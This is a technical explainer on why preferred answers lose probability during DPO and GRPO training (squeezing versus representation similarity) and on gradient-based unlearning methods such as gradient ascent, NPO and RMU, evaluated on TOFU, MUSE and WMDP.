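In 2024, Pal and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues, and Rafailov and colleagues all reported that preferred answers became less likely during direct preference optimization (DPO), an effect called likelihood displacement. The gap between preferred and rejected answers still grew because the probability of the rejected answers fell faster.

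Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a preferred answer from −140 to −160 and that of a rejected answer from −150 to −200. The gap between them grows by 30 relative to the reference model, so with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the preferred answer has become almost 500 million times less likely.

Ren and Sutherland explain the fall in the probability of good answers mainly by the squeezing effect. A rival explanation is that the fall comes from pairs of answers that the network represents in similar ways. The two explanations overlap, but they lead to different fixes.

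### What falls and what rises during DPO

For DPO, Ren and Sutherland give the error term of the influence decomposition as

G ≈ β(1 − a)(e₋ − e₊), where a = σ(β × gap)

Here e₊ is a vector with a 1 for the preferred token and 0 elsewhere, and e₋ is the same for the rejected token. Every step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and only the strength of the push changes. With β at 0.1, the factor β(1 − a) starts at 0.05, and in the example above it has shrunk to about 0.005. The push weakens as the gap grows, no matter how unlikely the preferred answer has become.

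This short formula holds only while both answers share the same preceding text, so the published version of the paper uses a separate error and similarity term K for each answer.

Ren and Sutherland finetuned models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on those models and tracked the probabilities of the preferred answer, the rejected answer, and rephrasings of each. All of these fell. The preferred answer fell most slowly, followed by two ChatGPT rephrasings of it, then the rephrasings of the rejected answer, and the rejected answer fell fastest. The rephrasings differed even though the model had trained on none of them. The similarity term predicts this order, because training pushes an answer's rephrasings in the same direction as the answer, but less strongly.

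None of the tracked answers gained probability during DPO, and they fell much faster than similar answers had during supervised finetuning at a similar learning rate. Similarity between answers doesn't explain why almost everything fell, because a rephrasing of the preferred answer should get a weak upward push, and an unrelated sentence hardly any push at all.

To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland fed the model the preferred answer up to each position, recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token, and added up the results. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. During supervised finetuning, the log-probability of the training answer itself had risen from −130 to −90. For a 100-token answer, a rise from −113 to −63 would mean that the top token's typical probability went from 0.32 to 0.53.

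The rise in this sum is good evidence that the predictions became more peaked. It is weaker evidence for squeezing in particular, because the top token can change between measurements, so the sum would also rise if probability had moved onto tokens that were unlikely at the start. The sum also isn't the probability of a text that the model would write, since the model never continues from its own choices.

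Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration helps explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference training. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and peaked predictions make it hard for a model to leave a loop. A model that repeats its last phrase with a probability of 0.5 each time will do so five times in a row in 3% of cases, compared with 59% at a probability of 0.9. This fits earlier work by Holtzman and colleagues that linked peaked predictions to repetitive text. However, the DPO curves show only probabilities, not how often the model repeated itself.

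### Raising the rejected answers first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making that answer more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by including both answers of each pair in supervised finetuning and then running DPO. The likelihood of the other answers they tracked fell more slowly than before. The sum for the top tokens dropped sharply when DPO began and rose more slowly afterwards. The drop makes sense because the rejected answer was now close to the model's most likely output, and penalizing the most likely output flattens the prediction.

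To see whether the answers improved too, they finetuned one model each way for two epochs, gave both the same DPO training, and had ChatGPT and Claude 3 compare the two models' answers.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate of the remedy, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate of the remedy, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the remedy makes the model slightly worse, as one would expect after training it to imitate rejected answers. After DPO, both judges rate it above an ordinary model given the same amount of DPO. The size of the advantage depends on the judge, and with Claude 3 it is almost zero after two epochs. Because the win rate is relative to the ordinary model, a higher one could mean that the remedy works better or that the ordinary model is getting worse.

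The remedy also doubles the number of answers in supervised finetuning, so a useful control would replace each rejected answer with a second good one. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from a broader starting distribution and have little to do with the rejected answers.

### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interference between training examples or between the tokens of an answer, or to the supervised finetuning that precedes DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, a group at Princeton showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers finetuned the model for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's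 probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Several forms of "yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
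| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The Princeton group calls displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers, such as those with the opposite meaning. In these runs, displacement was catastrophic when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The results were similar with IPO and with models trained without supervised finetuning.

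As in the earlier example of "hot", "warm" and "cold", DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction w₊ − w₋, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Apart from a constant that is the same for all of them, the log-probability of any third token z then changes in proportion to

w_z · (w₊ − w₋)

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (0, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels the component they share and leaves (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the vector for "No" and equal to the vector for "Yes". If the hidden vector moves by this difference, the probability of "No" falls from 0.80 to 0.72 and that of "Never" from 0.10 to 0.03, while that of "Yes" rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The example leaves out changes to the tokens' own vectors, which would favour "No".

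### A score for harmful pairs

With longer answers, the hidden vectors at different positions also affect each other. The Princeton group derived a formula that runs over all pairs of positions, multiplying the overlap of the two hidden vectors by a weight that depends on the model's predictions there. The weights lie between −2 and 2 and were mostly positive in the models they examined. Setting them all to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

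CHES = (Σh₊) · (Σh₋) − ‖Σh₊‖²

Σh₊ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and Σh₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. The formula behind the score resembles the influence decomposition for a network in which only the last layer trains. The overlaps replace K, and the formula's weights replace the error and normalizing terms.

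To test the score, the researchers took five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained three models on each group separately. In every model, groups with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred answers' probability, and the lowest-scoring groups produced a rise. The chance of five groups falling in this order at random is 1 in 120. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the answers and the overlap of their final hidden vectors, did not predict the falls.

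Part of this success may come from length. Over 99% of the overlaps between hidden vectors were positive in Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected answer adds positive terms to the score. If all hidden vectors were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 15 would score 10 × 15 − 10² = 50. Swapping the answers would give 15 × 10 − 15² = −75. The Princeton group noticed the correlation with length and used a length-normalized score in their later experiments, but their main comparison has no baseline that ranks pairs by length alone.

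In later experiments, the researchers tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a refusal counted as better than an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

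For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had learned to prefer "No" to "Never". DPO raised the refusal rate when the training data included only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised finetuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

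Filtering changed the content of the data as well as how similar the answers in each pair were. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, and only these pairs teach the model to refuse instead of complying. A developer could select them by their labels, without calculating scores. Comparing the two methods would show whether the score adds anything on this task.

### Squeezing or similarity

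Ren and Sutherland say that most of the Princeton conclusions agree with their own and that the main discrepancy concerns the squeezing effect, which they leave to future work. Both accounts trace the training updates, and in both, training on one answer affects others through overlaps inside the network. If squeezing is the main cause, the most harmful rejected answers are those the model would hardly ever write, whereas if similarity is the main cause, they are those that resemble the preferred answer, even if the model writes them often.

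The experiments with one-token answers clearly support similarity over squeezing as the explanation. The preferred token was the most likely one when DPO started, so squeezing would have made it even more likely, and its effect cancels out anyway when both tokens follow the same text. The refusal experiment also supports similarity. Both answers came from the model, so neither should have been especially unlikely, but the damage was severe.

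The squeezing effect better explains the DPO runs that used answers the model didn't generate itself. Similarity between the two answers in a pair doesn't explain why unrelated sentences lose probability so fast, or why predictions become more peaked throughout the preferred answer. The Princeton group also acknowledges that for longer answers, it is hard to describe in general which outputs gain probability.

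The CHES score has the better record of predicting which pairs in an ordinary dataset will do damage, since Ren and Sutherland did not test a score for individual pairs. Someone could further test the two explanations by sorting the same UltraFeedback pairs by both CHES score and the rejected answer's initial probability, then training on each combination of high and low. If unlikely rejected answers did harm only in pairs with high CHES scores, squeezing would explain less of the damage.

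Some later papers blur the distinction between the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as two names for one thing. According to its analysis, negative gradients become unstable partly because errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. For example, with a loss of ½λx² and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent multiplies x by 1 + 0.1λ. After ten steps, x has grown by a factor of 58 if λ is 5, but only 1.6 if λ is 0.5. As a remedy, the paper proposes sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training method that penalizes high curvature.

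### Correct answers that barely gain in GRPO

If unlikely rejected answers were the whole problem, a model that trained on its own fresh answers should largely escape it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for mathematics and programming, works this way:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
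3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update pushes every token of an answer up or down in proportion to the answer's advantage.

If a share c of the answers is correct, the advantage is √((1 − c)/c) for a correct answer and −√(c/(1 − c)) for a wrong one. With two correct answers out of eight, these are 1.73 and −0.58. With six correct, they are 0.58 and −1.73, so a rare mistake gets a heavy penalty. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO also limits how far each token's probability can move before the model writes new answers, but this limit has little effect when the model has only just written the answers.

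Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, point out that with such rewards GRPO amounts to preference training between a group of correct answers and a group of wrong ones. To measure the effect of a single update, they restored the original model for each mathematics question, had it write eight answers, made one GRPO update on them, and checked how much more likely the correct ones had become.

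In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the correct answers to many questions became less likely during training. In two Qwen models, many correct answers became only slightly more likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on incorrect answers and trained only on correct ones, the likelihood of correct answers often rose several times as much. But for some questions, it rose more in the Qwen mathematics model with the penalties in place. One possible reason is squeezing, which makes a correct answer more likely if it is already the most likely output.

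The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question in the study was how many odd positive numbers are also primes below 30. The wrong answer lists all the primes, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and gives a total of eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of this answer equally, including the correct list of primes.

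The advantages always add up to zero over the group, so if all eight answers contain the same step after the same text, the upward and downward pushes on it cancel. But if six answers are correct and only two of those contain the step, while both wrong answers do, the total push on it is 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73 = −2.3. The update then makes the step less likely even though it is correct, which also makes the correct answers that contain it less likely.

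Deng and colleagues extend the Princeton theory from pairs to groups, again using overlaps between hidden vectors. Their score for a whole question found half or more of the ten questions with the smallest gains, compared with about a fifth for random choice. To correct the problem, they calculate how much penalizing each token of a wrong answer would lower the probability of the correct answers. They reduce the penalty on a token if the result exceeds a threshold based on how strongly the correct answers support each other. Many of the selected tokens belong to correct steps, such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection" in the example.

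In the single-update test, removing the penalty on these tokens increased the gains for every question, and by much more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. Ren's thesis presents this as an extension of the influence decomposition, since the score can identify harmful tokens before the update. However, the test only measures how one update changes answers to the same question, not how thousands of updates on different questions add up.

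Full training runs gave smaller and less regular improvements. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the correction | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46% | 11.72% | 12.66% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06% | 26.96% | 28.48% | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10% | 41.14% | 41.94% | 0.80 |
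| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 19.10% | 37.80% | 39.60% | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36% | 33.88% | 36.30% | 2.42 |

The averages give equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes. One more solved problem adds 3.3 points on AIME24, which has 30 problems, and 2.5 points on the AMC set, which has 40. The largest improvement, for the 3-billion-parameter model, comes from one extra AIME problem and five extra AMC problems. On the other three benchmarks, which are larger, the corrected model did slightly worse on average. All five averages went up, which is encouraging, but it would take repeated runs to tell gains of this size from luck.

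### Weakening the penalty on whole answers

A few outlier tokens also seem to account for much of the displacement in DPO, according to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), which tracked probabilities token by token. A single token whose probability drops from 0.5 to 0.0005 lowers the log-probability of the whole answer by 6.9. The paper adds a regularization term aimed at these tokens, which keeps the probability of preferred answers roughly constant throughout DPO training.

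*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* instead weakens the penalty on entire rejected answers. It multiplies the rejected answer's part of the DPO gap by a "cooling weight",

w = σ((average log-probability per token − floor)/τ)

where the floor and τ are settings. With a floor of −2 and τ at 0.5, a rejected answer that averages −1 per token has a weight of 0.88, while one that averages −4 has a weight of 0.02 and almost drops out of training. This targets the unlikely answers that cause the worst squeezing.

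The experiments used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that describes images. After standard DPO, the most likely token often had a probability above 80%, compared with 50 to 60% under the new method. Calibration error, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with standard DPO and stayed around 0.08 to 0.10 with the new method. These are the changes one would expect from squeezing, and they appeared in a much larger model than those Ren and Sutherland used. The study does not report whether the preferred captions themselves became less likely.

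In the next table, BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how closely the captions match human-written ones, and MMMU is a test with questions about images from many subjects.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 35.2 | 136.5 | 71.8% |
| Standard DPO | 33.5 | 136.9 | 71.1% |
| Full new method | 39.6 | 142.6 | 74.6% |
| New method with a constant weight | 39.2 | 141.5 | 73.6% |
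| New method with an ordinary first stage | 35.8 | 138.9 | 72.8% |

Standard DPO lowered BLEU-4 below the level of supervised finetuning, which the study attributes to penalizing answers that were already unlikely. But CIDEr hardly changed, and on a second set of images it rose from 83.2 to 86.5. The rejected captions were minimally altered copies of the preferred ones. Under the similarity account, such pairs are among the most harmful, so the results don't show that penalizing unlikely answers caused the drop in BLEU-4.

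The modified first stage appears to contribute more to the improvement than the cooling weight, although the study credits the cooling weight with most of it. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowers BLEU-4 by 0.4 points, whereas replacing the modified first stage with ordinary supervised finetuning lowers it by 3.8. The first stage is also hard to interpret, because the text describes it as keeping enough probability on the rejected answers, but the formula penalizes the model when those answers become too likely. Taken literally, the formula does the opposite of Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO.

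Other remedies change the objective. Pal and colleagues analysed pairs that differ in one token and proposed an extra loss term that strongly raises the probability of a preferred answer when it has become too low. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) treats the fall in probability as a property of the DPO objective and replaces the KL penalty with other measures of divergence from the reference model. This approach is consistent with the analysis of the optimum, since a better objective could prevent the collapse whatever its cause in a particular run.

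### When the fall matters

A lower probability for the preferred answer is not a fault in itself, because the model can usually give many other good answers. For example, the probability of one sampled solution to a mathematics problem could fall from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁶² while the share of correct solutions rises from 40% to 50%.

Some of the fall may even be unavoidable. In 2024, Rafailov and his co-authors pointed to the supervised finetuning before DPO as a cause, and a simple identity supports them. Suppose supervised finetuning has worked so well that the reference model gives preferred answers exactly as often as they occur in the data. The average change in their log-probability is then

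E[log π(y₊) − log πref(y₊)] = −KL(πref‖π)

which can never be positive. Any change to the model makes preferred answers less likely on average, including changes that improve its answers. If the reference model gives two preferred answers a probability of 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, their average log-probability falls by 0.02. This can't be the only cause, because the Princeton group also found displacement in models that had skipped supervised finetuning.

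Experiments with GRPO directly test whether raising the probability of correct answers more leads to better results. Training without any penalties made the sampled correct answers much more likely in most cases. Yet in the full runs with the Qwen mathematics model, it averaged only 39.84%, 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO. The difference is small, and one AIME problem accounts for half of it, but it does not support the idea that developers should maximize these gains. Lowering the probability of mistakes is also useful. A step that appears equally often in correct and wrong answers gives little information about what makes an answer correct, so it is reasonable for GRPO to leave that step's probability alone.

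The fall in probability is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO tended to hurt performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such questions are correct. Unsafe requests are similar, because the model can do little except refuse or comply. In open conversation, much of the lost probability can go to other good answers. The Princeton group suggests this may be why DPO often improves general instruction-following despite displacement.

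Discarding the pairs that cause the largest falls may therefore waste useful data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs and instead trains on them in a planned order, called a curriculum. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, this gave better-aligned answers than either Pal and colleagues' loss term or an added supervised finetuning term. Filtering worked well for refusals, where most pairs taught the model nothing about whether to refuse, but it may remove much more useful data from a general dataset.

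Developers can check for harmful displacement by grading answers sampled before and after training, since the loss and the gap both improve whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic. In the refusal experiment, counting refusals was enough to reveal the damage. Open-ended tasks are harder to check, because the probability may move to answers that nobody thought to look for.

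## Gradient-based unlearning

The simplest unlearning methods lower the probability that a finished model assigns to a forget set, such as one person's records, a copyrighted novel or hazardous technical material. Unlike preference training, which pairs each penalty on a rejected answer with a push towards a preferred one, these methods only penalize. Privacy laws in the EU and California let people demand the deletion of their data, and retraining a large model after every request would cost too much.

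### What counts as forgetting

The usual goal of unlearning is retrain equivalence, meaning that the unlearned model behaves like one trained without the forget set. The retrained model wouldn't give answers in the forget set a probability of zero, because it could still guess some of them. An unlearned model that gets everything about the forget set wrong has therefore changed too much.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made this goal testable with 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one. The researchers finetuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since no pretrained model has heard of these authors, a model finetuned on the remaining ones can stand in for the retrained model. The benchmark has two scores:

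- **Forget quality** compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a correct paraphrase, adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' truth ratios and gives a p-value, which is low when they clearly differ. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success.
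- **Model utility** is the harmonic mean of nine scores on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. A single bad score pulls it down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 give 0.31, whereas their ordinary average is 0.81.

Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions and is hard to compare between tasks of different sizes. The two cumulative distributions can differ by about 0.3 at their widest point and still pass with the 40 questions of the 1% task, but by only about 0.1 with the 400 questions of the 10% task. Small forget sets may look easier partly because the test is weaker. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) nevertheless calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

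*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning methods on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still reproduce the exact wording or answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. It also measures how much knowledge of the retained text remains, and how well a method handles larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

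*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead evaluates unlearning with several thousand multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A good method lowers accuracy on these questions towards 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, while maintaining accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The benchmark has no retrained model for comparison, so a model can meet both criteria and still be far from retrain equivalence.

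### The damage from gradient ascent

Gradient ascent on the forget set is the most common starting point. It reverses the sign of the training updates, which developers hope will roughly undo what the model learned from that text. On the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues found that models began to produce gibberish on all four sets of questions after only two epochs, with one answer about an author's career breaking off into "running running running". The gibberish appeared even with methods that also trained on retained data.

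The damage was worse for subjects closer to the forget set. Maini and colleagues removed 5% of the invented authors from a Llama 2 model, using gradient ascent together with training on retained data. The model's answers about the remaining invented authors deteriorated sharply, its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its answers about world facts hardly changed. The similarity term K in the influence decomposition would predict this order.

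Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the breakdown catastrophic collapse. On the 1% task, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply because the forgotten answers became much less likely than in the retrained model, so the two models differed again. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding it requires a retrained model, which a developer doesn't have in practice. Zhang and colleagues also found no pattern in when the peak occurs.

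Lee and colleagues found an even faster collapse. They stopped each run after the first epoch in which the model's score on the news it was meant to retain fell below the retrained model's 55.0 out of 100. The model trained with gradient ascent finished with a score of 0, so it must have lost all of this knowledge within a single epoch. It also scored 0 on the news it was meant to forget, where the retrained model scored 33.1.

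That model came closest to passing the privacy test on news. The test measures whether an outsider can distinguish the forget set from similar text that was never in the training data, by comparing how well the model predicts each. A method can fail by leaving the model too good at predicting the forget set or by making it unusually bad at it. A model that can no longer predict any text well avoids both failures, so a good privacy score means little unless the model still works.

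### Why gradient ascent goes too far

Gradient ascent amounts to minimizing

L = E[log π(y|x)]

over the prompts x and answers y of the forget set. Suppose a retrained model would give a forgotten answer a probability of 0.01, for a loss of −4.6. A model that gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has a lower loss, −23.0, and the loss has no lower bound at all. The retrained model is therefore not the best solution, and there is no best solution for training to reach. The loss also doesn't depend on what the model produces instead of the forgotten answer, so it rates gibberish and a sensible guess equally. Only stopping limits the harm.

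The lack of a finite optimum doesn't fully explain why gradient ascent can ruin a model, because ordinary cross-entropy training has no finite optimum either and rarely does this. The updates in gradient ascent also grow over time, whereas those in ordinary training shrink, and the squeezing effect moves the probability taken from the unlearned text onto whichever other outputs were already most likely.

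This process is misleading for memorized text because the token to forget starts out as the most likely one. The table shows repeated gradient ascent on such a token, with each token's logit as a parameter and a learning rate of 1.

| Steps | Memorized token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.741 | 0.197 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.311 | 0.593 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.930 | 0.045 |
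| 12 | 0.001 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

At first the updates are weak and both alternatives gain probability. Once the memorized token is no longer dominant, the updates become stronger and the second token gains almost all of the probability. It starts a little over twice as likely as the third token and ends about 130 times as likely, though nothing in the forget set indicates that it is a better answer. The useful stopping point is within a few steps of the collapse, which fits the narrow peak that Zhang and colleagues observed.

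The toy example has one position, but a real forget set has many thousands, and most of them hold ordinary words. Penalizing every token of a news article also penalizes "the", "said" and correct grammar, which the model needs for all other text. This may be why plain gradient ascent damaged the news model so much. Squeezing is a plausible cause of the repeated words, but the evidence is indirect because the unlearning studies did not track where the probability went at each position.

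### A penalty that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, is DPO without the preferred answer. Its loss is

L = (2/β) E[log(1 + (π(y|x)/πref(y|x))^β)]

where the reference model is the model before unlearning. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

2π^β / (π^β + πref^β)

The weight starts at 1, so the first update is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it is about 0.77 when the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, and about 0.18 when the answer is 10 billion times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

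The weight falls faster for longer answers than these numbers suggest, because it depends on the probability of the whole answer. If the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.90 to 0.025, as in the table, the weight is still 0.82. If the probability of every token in a 20-token answer falls by the same factor, the weight is about 0.0015. With the same β, unlearning therefore stops after a much smaller change per token when the answer is long.

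Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression with forget examples that overlap very little, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The table illustrates the difference with a model that has two possible answers. It gives the log-odds of the forgotten answer, starting at 0, with a learning rate of 1.

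| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | −7 |
| 100 | −99 | −30 |
| 1,000 | −999 | −53 |

NPO's loss cannot go below zero, and it reaches zero only if the model gives the forgotten answers a probability of exactly zero, so the retrained model is still not the optimum. NPO works better because its training path stays near useful solutions for longer. The logarithmic rate assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradient and would gradually cancel a shrinking one too, so the benefit could be smaller in long runs. The TOFU runs lasted only about 125 updates for the 10% task, too few for much of this to happen.

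On TOFU, only NPO-based methods passed the forget-quality threshold when removing 5% of the authors. They also produced more readable text. A successfully unlearned model answered questions about the removed authors in fluent sentences of the usual form, but with wrong details. This meets the standard of retrain equivalence, because a model finetuned only on the other authors would also invent an answer. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations would prefer "I don't know", but models trained to give that answer for the forget set also gave it in response to commonsense questions.

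In exchange for its stability, NPO forgets less per update. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured the effect of each method's gradients and found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

Simple NPO (SimNPO), which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the reference model. In the form that Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, used, the weight becomes

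2π^β / (1 + π^β)

The weight now depends on how likely the answer is, not on how far its probability has fallen. An answer that starts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has a weight of 0.18 from the first update, compared with 1 under NPO. This should limit squeezing, which is worst when the penalized output is already unlikely. The drawback is that a long text also has a low total probability, even if the model assigns each token a high probability. A 100-token passage with a probability of 0.8 per token starts with a weight of only about 0.19.

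### Training on what the model should keep

Most practical methods add a loss term for retained data. This can be a retain loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy on text the model should still know, or a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on that text close to those of the original model. Both change the optimum as well as the training path, because a model that writes gibberish everywhere is now heavily penalized on that text.

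On TOFU's task of forgetting 10% of its fictitious authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed the forget-quality threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forget quality, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that the retained examples preserve the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model resembles one retrained without the forgotten data. At a weight of 5, forget quality fell again. With loss weights tuned to each task, the method could remove even 50% or 90% of the fictitious authors and keep utility above 0.55.

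Lee and colleagues got much worse results with news articles. The table shows how closely the models' output matched the true text or answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Exact wording, forgotten articles | Facts, forgotten articles | Facts, retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
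| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

With NPO alone, the model collapsed as completely as it did with gradient ascent, so slower divergence in theory doesn't guarantee a usable model. When NPO was combined with a retain loss, the model could barely reproduce the forgotten articles but could still answer most of the questions about them that it could answer before. The KL penalty protected more of the retained knowledge, partly because it also prevented much of the forgetting, and with it NPO and gradient ascent performed almost identically. Utility declined further when Lee and colleagues made the forget set four times as large, or split that larger set into four requests and processed them in sequence.

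Other researchers replace gradient ascent. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) attributes the drop in utility on TOFU to gradient ascent, because using a different loss function on the forget set largely prevented the drop. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) swaps the roles of the forget and retain sets and obtains the unlearned model from a difference in logits. This method reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task. On the larger tasks, its answers about forgotten authors were the closest to the retrained model's, while the older methods produced mostly nonsense.

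For WMDP, Li and colleagues change the model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities. Their method, which later papers call RMU, pushes the activations on hazardous text in a chosen direction and keeps those on harmless text near their original values. RMU can still damage the model's knowledge of related sciences. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to three models and used this damage to test a tool that detects side effects.

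*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported lower WMDP accuracy than RMU in biology and cybersecurity, with slightly higher MMLU scores, on two small models, Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B. The comparison covers MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where one would expect damage. Its method uses null-space projection, which generally means restricting parameter changes to directions that don't affect chosen outputs. In the two-parameter model from the first section, moving along (2, −1) never changes w₁ + 2w₂, so any forgetting along that direction would preserve that answer.

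### The same training data in a different order

All of these methods start from the finished model without considering how it was trained. Yu and colleagues show that the finished model alone isn't enough information for what they call local methods, which use only gradients from the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO without retained data are all local. Two models that went through the same training stages in different orders can respond differently to the same unlearning procedure and forget set.

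Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than data. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other on B and then A. At each stage, a penalty keeps the parameters near their previous values, so the two models end up slightly apart. If Δ₀ is the difference between their parameters, it becomes

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

after t steps of gradient ascent, where M depends only on the learning rate and the inputs in the forget set. Any part of the difference that lies in the directions of those inputs grows exponentially.

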